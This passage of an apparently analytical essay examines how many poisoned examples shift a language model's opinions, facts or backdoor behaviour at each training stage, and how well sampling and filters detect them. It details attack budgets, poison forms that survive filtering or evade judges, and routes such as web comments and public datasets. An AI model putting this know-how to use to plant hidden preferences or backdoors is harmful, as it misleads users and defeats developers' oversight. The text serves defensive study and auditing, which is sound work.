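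The shift grows gradually here too, from 3 points to nearly 20, and levels off at around 2.6 million tokens. At about 50 tokens for each question and answer, that is roughly 50,000 poisoned examples. The 11-point shift in the largest model took about 10,000. These were copies of only 40 distinct texts.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar amount of poison per opinion, although the overall figure they report is much larger. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, split across 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, so each comparison got about 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the data. An attack again counted as successful if the model assigned the attacker's sentence a higher probability than its rival. The share of comparisons that passed this test rose at every model size, for both products and facts, by at most about 25 percentage points.

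The false facts included claims that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest and that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. The web contains far more clean text about these subjects than about printers, but that text did not prevent the shift. After all its training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about Texas and California with the false claim that Texas was slightly smaller and a made-up area for each state.

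Both teams compared the probabilities of prepared sentences, so a score can rise without any change in what users read. If a model's preference for HP rises from 45% to 55% in such a comparison, that counts as a success, but most users would hardly notice. The Texas answer shows that the attack can change the text a model writes, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

### What remains after instruction tuning

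Graf and colleagues then trained their models on the chat and safety parts of Olmo 3's instruction data, with no poison. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift caused by the highest poison rate, whereas the two largest kept less than 15%. In those two models, the remaining shift was between 0.9 and 3.3 points at every poison rate, and a hundred times more poison made no consistent difference. Shifts this small are hard to tell from noise because the test had only 20 questions for each of three brand pairs.

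This seems to conflict with the result of Zhang and colleagues, who still measured a shift after instruction tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They saw no clear effect of model size either. The two studies used different instruction data, and the newer set may have been larger and better at teaching a model how to answer. Graf and colleagues also poisoned each model on a single comparison, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 100, which may have taught a more general habit of giving one-sided answers. Neither team tested these explanations.

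Nothing in the brand poison conflicts with safety training, so its disappearance is also some evidence against the idea that later training mostly removes what it contradicts. Learning to write balanced, helpful answers might be enough to weaken a preference for one brand.

The form of the poison also affected whether its effect survived instruction tuning. The team tried poison labeled as a user and an assistant, poison labeled "Q" and "A", and poison without labels, which would be the hardest to filter out. In the largest model, all three versions shifted preferences by 18 to 19 points after pretraining. After instruction tuning, the two labeled versions left a shift of 2 to 3 points and the unlabeled version left none.

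An attacker could plant such text in the comment sections of other people's websites. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. They simulated the attack by replacing those comments with poison, without posting anything. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and Olmo 3's filters kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13% of all pages, so they conclude that an attacker would have to try at least 100,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

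That overstates the work, because nobody can post on the 96.6% of pages without comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of attempts would succeed, so the 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments. The 10,000 examples behind the 11-point shift would take about 260,000, which would probably require automated accounts. Many sites have protections against such accounts, which the simulation left out.

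Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, and poisoned opinions survive this better than gibberish does. In the team's test, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the claims about brands, because those claims read like ordinary sentences.

### Opinions in instruction data

If instruction tuning largely decides which opinions a model gives, an attacker who wants to change those opinions has a better chance with instruction data than with pretraining data. Early experiments needed few examples. Wan and colleagues reported in 2023 that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat a chosen phrase, such as a person's name, as negative across many tasks. In the same year, Yan and colleagues raised the share of negative answers about one politician from 0% to 40% by poisoning 52 examples, or 0.1% of an instruction dataset. Shu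 and colleagues used a language model to write training responses that included a brand name.

These models are more than three years old and much weaker than current ones, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. They still illustrate how few other examples may counter a planted opinion at this stage. A general instruction dataset with about 52,000 pairs probably contains only a handful about any one politician. The politician's name then works much like a trigger, and the attacker's 52 examples may be most of the examples about that politician.

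Olmo 3's Instruct dataset has 2.15 million pairs, so 52 examples would be 0.0024% of it, and 0.1% would be 2,150 examples. If the formula holds, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs should depend on how many pairs in the dataset concern the same person or product, which a developer can find with a text search. Neither 52 examples nor 0.1% is then likely to be the right amount. The dataset's chatbot conversations might include hundreds of clean pairs about a prominent politician and none about a small printer company.

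The 52 to 100 instruction-data examples are at least a hundred times fewer than the 10,000 or more pretraining examples per opinion above. The gap between the stages is, if anything, larger than these counts suggest, because a change in what 40% of answers say is much more visible than an 11-point shift in which of two sentences is more probable. Clean preference training could still follow, and these instruction-data figures don't show how much of the effect would remain after it.

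Poisoning preference data seems to work less well for this goal. The brand attack of Fu and colleagues had little effect until nearly 3% of the preference pairs were poisoned, although the comparison may be inexact because DPO comes after instruction tuning.

### False facts in a finished model

More recent work instills beliefs in models by training them on documents instead of sample answers. A model's "belief" here means only that its answers consistently treat a claim as true. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that present a false claim as true, and researchers train an already trained model on them as if they were more pretraining text. Researchers usually do this to study safety rather than to attack a model.

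Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each false fact, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The pages kept the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations. The team tested 24 facts, which they sorted by how strongly existing knowledge contradicts them:

- events after the model's original training data ends, which nothing in that data contradicts
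- false but conceivable recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to another league
- subtle technical errors, such as a wrong explanation of why Roman concrete repairs itself
- blatant errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

Most of the beliefs persisted when the team told the model that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against them for four turns, but the blatant errors did not. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity used it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

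The number of documents was the same for every fact, so this is good evidence that a model's existing knowledge can make it harder to poison. It also suggests that counting the clean passages that state a fact is too crude a measure of this resistance. Few texts state the law of gravity outright, but many facts about planets and satellites depend on it, and a false version conflicts with all of them.

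The variety and apparent trustworthiness of poisoned documents matter as well as their number. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents produced more general beliefs than paraphrases of one description. They also cite earlier findings that models resolve conflicting claims partly by how often each claim appears and partly by how trustworthy its source looks. An attacker might therefore change a model's beliefs more with 1,000 convincing articles of different kinds than with 10,000 near-copies of a comment.

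These results don't establish the minimum number of documents an attack needs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also used 40,000 documents per fact, at about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 for a single pass. It also got a weaker effect with 200 to 500 documents per fact, but the prompt itself stated the false fact, which an attacker can't count on, and the model gave up the fact more easily when challenged.

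These budgets are hundreds of times larger than the 50 to 100 examples that change a finished model's language or its opinion of a person. Part of the difference is that the researchers wanted the model to keep its new beliefs when challenged and apply them to related tasks. Someone who only wants a support chatbot to state a wrong refund period may need far fewer examples, particularly if nothing else in the company's fine-tuning data mentions refunds.

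An attacker may not have to state the opinion. According to a LessWrong post on pretraining poisoning, fine-tuning on harmless-looking biographical details can lead a model to take on the whole persona they suggest. Counting clean and poisoned texts on the topic would then miss the poisoned examples, because they never mention it.

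## What it costs to inspect each dataset

A person could, in principle, read all of a small dataset, which makes it look safer than a large one. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they contrast pretraining data with hand-checked post-training data. But few developers will read two million instruction pairs in full, so the protection depends on how many examples a reviewer must sample before finding a poisoned one, and on whether the reviewer would recognize it.

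### Reading at random

Suppose a dataset of *N* examples contains *k* poisoned ones, and a reviewer reads *m* examples at random. Let *q* be the chance that the reviewer recognizes a poisoned example when reading it. Then

P(find at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − *qk*/*N*)^*m*

For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example, *m* has to be about 3*N*/(*qk*). Doubling the dataset size or halving *q* doubles the number of examples to read. The table assumes that the reader recognizes every poisoned example they read (*q* = 1), and it uses the poison budgets of the attacks in earlier sections.

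| Dataset and attack | Poisoned examples | All examples | Reads for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, gibberish | 250 | 260 million | 3.1 million |
| Pretraining, attacker's command | 500,000 | 100 million | 600 |
| Instruction data, harmful compliance | 90 | 24,500 | 800 |
| The same 90 examples in Olmo 3's Instruct set | 90 | 2.15 million | 72,000 |
| Preference data, harmful compliance | 638 | 42,537 | 200 |
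| Customer's fine-tuning data, harmful compliance | 30 | 1,000 | 100 |

(The pretraining rows assume 1,000 tokens per document. At Olmo 3's average of 1,500, the 3.1 million reads would fall to 2.1 million.)

The usual claim that poison is easier to find in the later stages of training holds only when poisoned documents make up a larger share of the dataset (*k*/*N*). Finding one of the 90 poisoned refusals takes 800 reads, which one person can do in a few days, while finding one of the 250 gibberish documents takes three million, which is not feasible. But the 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues added were short, so they made up about one document in 200 despite being only 0.1% of the tokens. A reader who recognized every poisoned document would find one of these sooner than one of the 90 refusals. If 90 examples would still be enough in a dataset as large as Olmo 3's, finding one there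 would take 72,000 reads.

A reviewer who can guess the attacker's goal can read far fewer examples. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, all 90 poisoned examples were among 4,500 harmful requests, so sampling only those requests reduces the number to read from 800 to about 150. In Olmo 3's Instruct set, sampling only the roughly 110,000 safety examples means reading about 3,700 of them. This method doesn't help against an attacker with a different goal, such as making the model recommend a product.

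If all the poisoned examples contain the same trigger, an inspector who identifies it in one example can find the rest in seconds with a text search. This doesn't work when the examples promote an opinion in many different wordings, because they share no common string.

### What a filter changes

A program can examine every example, so it has no sampling problem. If it catches a share *r* of the poison (its recall) and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean examples, it flags *rk* poisoned examples and *f*(*N* − *k*) clean ones.

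A filter with perfect recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag all 90 poisoned examples in the instruction dataset, along with about 245 clean ones. At a minute each, one person could sort them in under six hours. In the pretraining dataset, it would flag all 250 poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones, which would take that person 43,000 hours to sort, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

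Developers don't have to sort the flagged documents, so screening pretraining data is less hopeless than that comparison suggests. They can delete all of them and lose 1% of the corpus, far less than Olmo 3's ordinary quality rules remove. False alarms are a bigger problem when clean examples are expensive to replace, as with refusals written by paid experts.

For pretraining, then, recall matters more. If an attack needs *k* examples to reach training, and the filter removes a share *r* of them, the attacker has to supply

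*k* / (1 − *r*)

A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 2,500, and one that removes 99% raises it to 25,000. By the estimate in the previous section, an attacker must post about 6,300 website comments to get 250 documents into training. A 90% filter would raise that to 63,000, which is a nuisance for someone with automated accounts but perhaps not a barrier.

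The same filter helps more in a small dataset, because the extra poisoned examples needed to get past it are easier to find. To get 90 poisoned refusals past a 90% filter, the attacker needs 900, a fifth of all the refusals in the experiment. Anyone who read 80 random examples before filtering would probably find a poisoned one. In the pretraining corpus, 2,500 poisoned documents are still only one in 104,000.

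Hu and colleagues argue that when an attack needs little poison, a filter must catch nearly all of it. This is true of an attack with 250 gibberish documents, but less true of their own, which used 500,000. A filter that removed 90% of those would leave 50,000, and with that many, their rare-string backdoor worked on only 0.8% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

These calculations assume that misses are independent, with each poisoned example having a 10% chance of getting through. Real misses are probably correlated. A filter that misses one article praising a printer will likely miss the next thousand, and its 90% recall on other kinds of poison won't make this attack harder. The same applies to *q*. If reviewers always recognize four kinds of poison out of five and never recognize the fifth, more reading won't raise their detection rate above 80%.

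### What filters recognize

Gibberish should be the easiest poison to spot. The most relevant test comes from the attack in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which many people cite as hard to filter. The attack was designed to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. By poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens, it made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training data. Souly and colleagues take this as a sign that defenders can't rely on data filtering alone.

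The experiment doesn't support that conclusion yet. The target behavior is absent from the data, but the poison is a jumble of unrelated words and fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf quality classifier over it, and every poisoned sample was marked as low quality. They don't report how many clean documents the classifier would also reject, but pretraining pipelines already use similar ones. They also suggest filtering by perplexity, but the evidence for that is weaker. The poison's perplexity averaged 8.6, which on the usual scale is far below the 100 that Zhang and colleagues used to define gibberish, and Bouaziz and colleagues give no figure for clean text.

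The pretraining attack known to need the fewest poisoned documents may also be the easiest to filter, because each of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contains hundreds of random tokens. The 250 includes only documents that reach training, so an attacker on the web might have to post far more.

Filters also do well against ordinary backdoor poison in instruction data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two defenses on a standard dataset whose poisoned examples contain a strange trigger word. One compared each word's frequency with its frequency in a reference dataset, and the other asked a language model to look for suspicious themes. Both caught 100% of the poisoned examples. The frequency comparison flagged no clean examples, while the language model flagged 6% of them.

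#### Text that reads like everything else

Results are much worse when the poison is plausible prose. Graf and colleagues ran web pages with planted comments about brands through the Olmo 3 filters. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% got through in all. The filters caught about 95% of the poisoned pages because they remove most pages, and only 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments got through. Filtering therefore reduced the poison's share of the remaining pages by only about a quarter.

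Deduplication made no difference either, probably because it compares whole documents and each comment was on a different page. But attackers may gain little from polishing their comments. When a language model revised comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, survival did not improve significantly, perhaps because the rest of the page matters more than the comment.

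Having a model rewrite each document is more selective. In the team's test on jailbreak poison, the harmful content survived rewriting in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. The poison can't install the intended backdoor without its trigger, so rewriting could weaken such an attack even if nobody recognizes it. Rewriting offers less protection against opinions, which mostly survived.

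At the fine-tuning stage, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests filters on data contributed by many people. The poisoned examples, meant to extract private data from the finished model, look like normal question-and-answer pairs on the right subject. In most configurations, three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found no poison. The best result was an F1 score of 0.378 (F1 combines recall with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and 1 is perfect). That detector missed most of the poison, though its score implies that it caught at least 23%. By the formula above, the attacker would need at most twice as many examples to make up for the ones it removed.

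#### Reasoning with correct answers

Training data for reasoning models contains long worked solutions. Checking only the final answers would miss the attack in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), which altered the reasoning but left the questions and correct answers unchanged. With 10 poisoned examples among 1,000, a 14-billion-parameter model recommended the attacker's chosen textbook on 79% of relevant questions. In another test, poisoned chemistry solutions led a model to recommend a particular privacy product 69% of the time.

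They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how consistent each piece of reasoning was. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of clean examples, it caught 4% of the poisoned ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 14%, it caught 41% of the poisoned examples in one version of the attack and 18% in another. Deleting a random 14% of the dataset would catch 14% of the poisoned examples, so for the second version the ratings were barely better than chance. Filtering by perplexity was worse than chance because it removed 15% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the clean ones. Each percentage is based on only 100 poisoned or 100 clean examples, but that is enough to reveal a useful filter.

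Solutions in public reasoning datasets often run to thousands of tokens, which makes them slower to inspect. If one takes 15 minutes to read properly, a dataset of 1,000 takes 250 hours, as long as several thousand short instruction pairs. Even after reading all 1,000, a reviewer with *q* = 0.04, equal to the rater's recall at a 2% false-alarm rate, would have only a one-in-three chance of recognizing any of the 10 poisoned examples.

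#### Poison with nothing to find

The hidden-German experiment relied on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits even though the output is unrelated to them. This pushes *q* towards zero. When Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, it mostly failed to transfer between model families, which made it less useful to an attacker.

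Draganov and colleagues removed much of that limit. Their poisoned data consists of short, ordinary answers to everyday instructions, written by a model told to favor some person, country or religion. The answers don't mention the favored subject. Data written by Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several open models.

No filter in the main comparison caught more than 6% of this poison, not even a language-model judge given a description of the attack, the favored subject and the model that wrote the data. Without this information, the judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset. For one subject, GPT-4.1 named the attacker's choice as its favorite in 64% of answers after training on the data with a random tenth removed. The rate was 66% when the informed judge had filtered the data, and still 44% when another model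 had rewritten every answer in the data.

Telling a judge what to look for helps when individual examples contain visible signs of the attack. The briefed judge caught every example in a dataset of harmless-looking facts that together suggest the persona of Adolf Hitler, and a similar judge caught every example in two attacks that hide a code in ordinary multiple-choice answers.

In the main experiments, however, every example was poisoned, and smaller tests suggest that the attack's success depends on the poison's share of the dataset. In those tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Slipping 90 poisoned examples into a large dataset would therefore achieve nothing. The threat is a dataset that comes entirely from one untrusted source, where even the first example a reviewer reads is poisoned and the reviewer doesn't notice.

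#### Labels that are wrong anyway

Flipped preference pairs are hard to recognize because clean preference data, including HH-RLHF, also contains bad labels. A reviewer who finds an unsafe response marked as better could be looking at either poison or an annotator's mistake.

The same noise also limits automatic checks. Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model, trained without poison, disagreed with the labels on about 27% of test pairs. If it were used to filter 42,537 pairs, 638 of them flipped, it would flag roughly 11,300 clean pairs and about 470 flipped ones. Counting repeated phrases might work better, since every flipped pair must contain the trigger, but an ordinary English phrase could easily occur hundreds of times in clean data.

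The readers in all these tests were programs or language models. Draganov and colleagues say their poisoned examples looked benign to them, but they did not formally test human reviewers. The argument for hand-checked data therefore depends on a value of *q* for a careful person that is mostly guesswork.

### Who can add examples

An attacker also has to get the poison into the dataset, and pretraining data is the most open to this. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could alter known web sources. According to Graf and colleagues, Carlini's team bought expired web addresses that published datasets still pointed to, and showed that someone could edit Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism, but an edit made just before the site's periodic snapshot can end up in the copy that developers download. Carlini and colleagues' estimate of 6.5% for English Wikipedia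 assumes edits timed this way.

Wikipedia has since become a smaller target. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's source data. If that share also holds for the final mix of 3.87 billion documents, Wikipedia supplies about 2.6 million of them, and 6.5% of those is still around 170,000, which is plenty for an attack that needs 250. But editing so many closely watched pages at once would attract attention, and the developer could replace this one source with a clean copy.

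Comment sections are a much broader target. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues examined, about 23% accepted a comment without an account. The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will use, so they have to post on many. Online advertising doesn't work, though it would offer even more places to insert text. The team found no text ads in more than a million ad slots in crawled pages, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's code.

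Attackers could reach post-training data through outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied this route much less. A contractor can write both the prompt and the answer, and a few dozen examples could be a normal day's work. But the contractor also takes a greater risk than someone who posts a poisoned comment on the web. A company that records who wrote each example can trace one bad refusal to a name and then read everything else that person submitted, while a web comment may lead only to a throwaway account.

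Anyone can upload a public instruction dataset, so an attacker can control every example in one without infiltrating anything. The difficulty is getting developers to choose it, but popular datasets reach many people. Chaudhari and colleagues list one collection of reasoning examples with 76,000 downloads a month, and another of just 1,000 examples with about 2,000 downloads a month. Training on their poisoned datasets also raised models' scores on standard mathematics and science tests by about 10 points or more, so a developer who judges datasets by benchmark scores would have a reason to keep them.

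Using models to write most responses, as Olmo 3 does, keeps out malicious contractors but shifts the risk to whoever runs the model. If the model has a hidden preference, every answer it writes may carry that preference, and Draganov and colleagues show that reading the answers may not reveal it. For such data, checking which model wrote it and under what instructions makes more sense than sampling the text.

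### A 200-hour audit

Suppose a company has 200 hours of reviewers' time to inspect four datasets. The sizes and budgets below come from the experiments, except those for the customer's dataset, a made-up file of 2,000 support conversations. The values of *q* and the reading times are guesses. *q* is low for the preference data because a wrong label is weak evidence of poisoning.

| Dataset | Examples | Poison | *q* | Minutes per read | Reads for a 95% chance | Hours |
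|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 260 million | 250 | 0.9 | 3 | 3.5 million | 173,000 |
| Instruction data | 24,500 | 90 | 0.8 | 2 | 1,020 | 34 |
| Preference data | 42,537 | 638 | 0.2 | 3 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Customer's data | 2,000 | 30 | 0.8 | 2 | 250 | 8 |

Inspecting the three smaller datasets takes 92 hours in total. Reading random pretraining documents for the remaining 108 hours would cover 2,160 of them, with a 0.2% chance of finding a poisoned one, so the company should use that time elsewhere.

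The next 59 hours are best spent finishing the customer's dataset, which takes 67 hours to read in full, because no later training will weaken any poison in it. At *q* = 0.8, a full reading finds about 24 of the 30 poisoned examples. The remaining six would probably be too few for the attack to work, even if no one searches the text for the trigger.

That leaves 49 hours, some of which the company should use to measure *q*. It can mix 50 harmless test examples, written to resemble poison, into the reviewers' reading. If reviewers flag 40, *q* is about 0.8 for that kind of poison. At two minutes each, the examples add less than two hours of reading.

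The remaining review effort can go to the pretraining corpus, as long as reviewers decide on sources and rules rather than check individual documents. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, treating pages with open comment forms as riskier, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to see what strangers have added. One such rule covers millions of documents, and reviewers can test it by running known poisoned documents through a copy of the pipeline and counting how many remain.

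The plan is no longer practical for a developer working at Olmo 3's scale. If 90 of the 2.15 million instruction pairs were poisoned, inspecting the instruction data alone would take about 3,000 hours, or 150 if reviewers read only the safety examples.

The plan also depends on the guesses for *q*. If the poison looks innocuous and *q* is 0.02 throughout, the same hours give a 7% chance of finding any in the instruction data, 26% in the preference data and 45% in the customer's data, even though reviewers read all of the customer's data. Against such poison, reviewers might do better to use some of their reading time to question the trained model. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judge found something odd in every evaluation of a model whose preference needed no trigger, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked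 much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.
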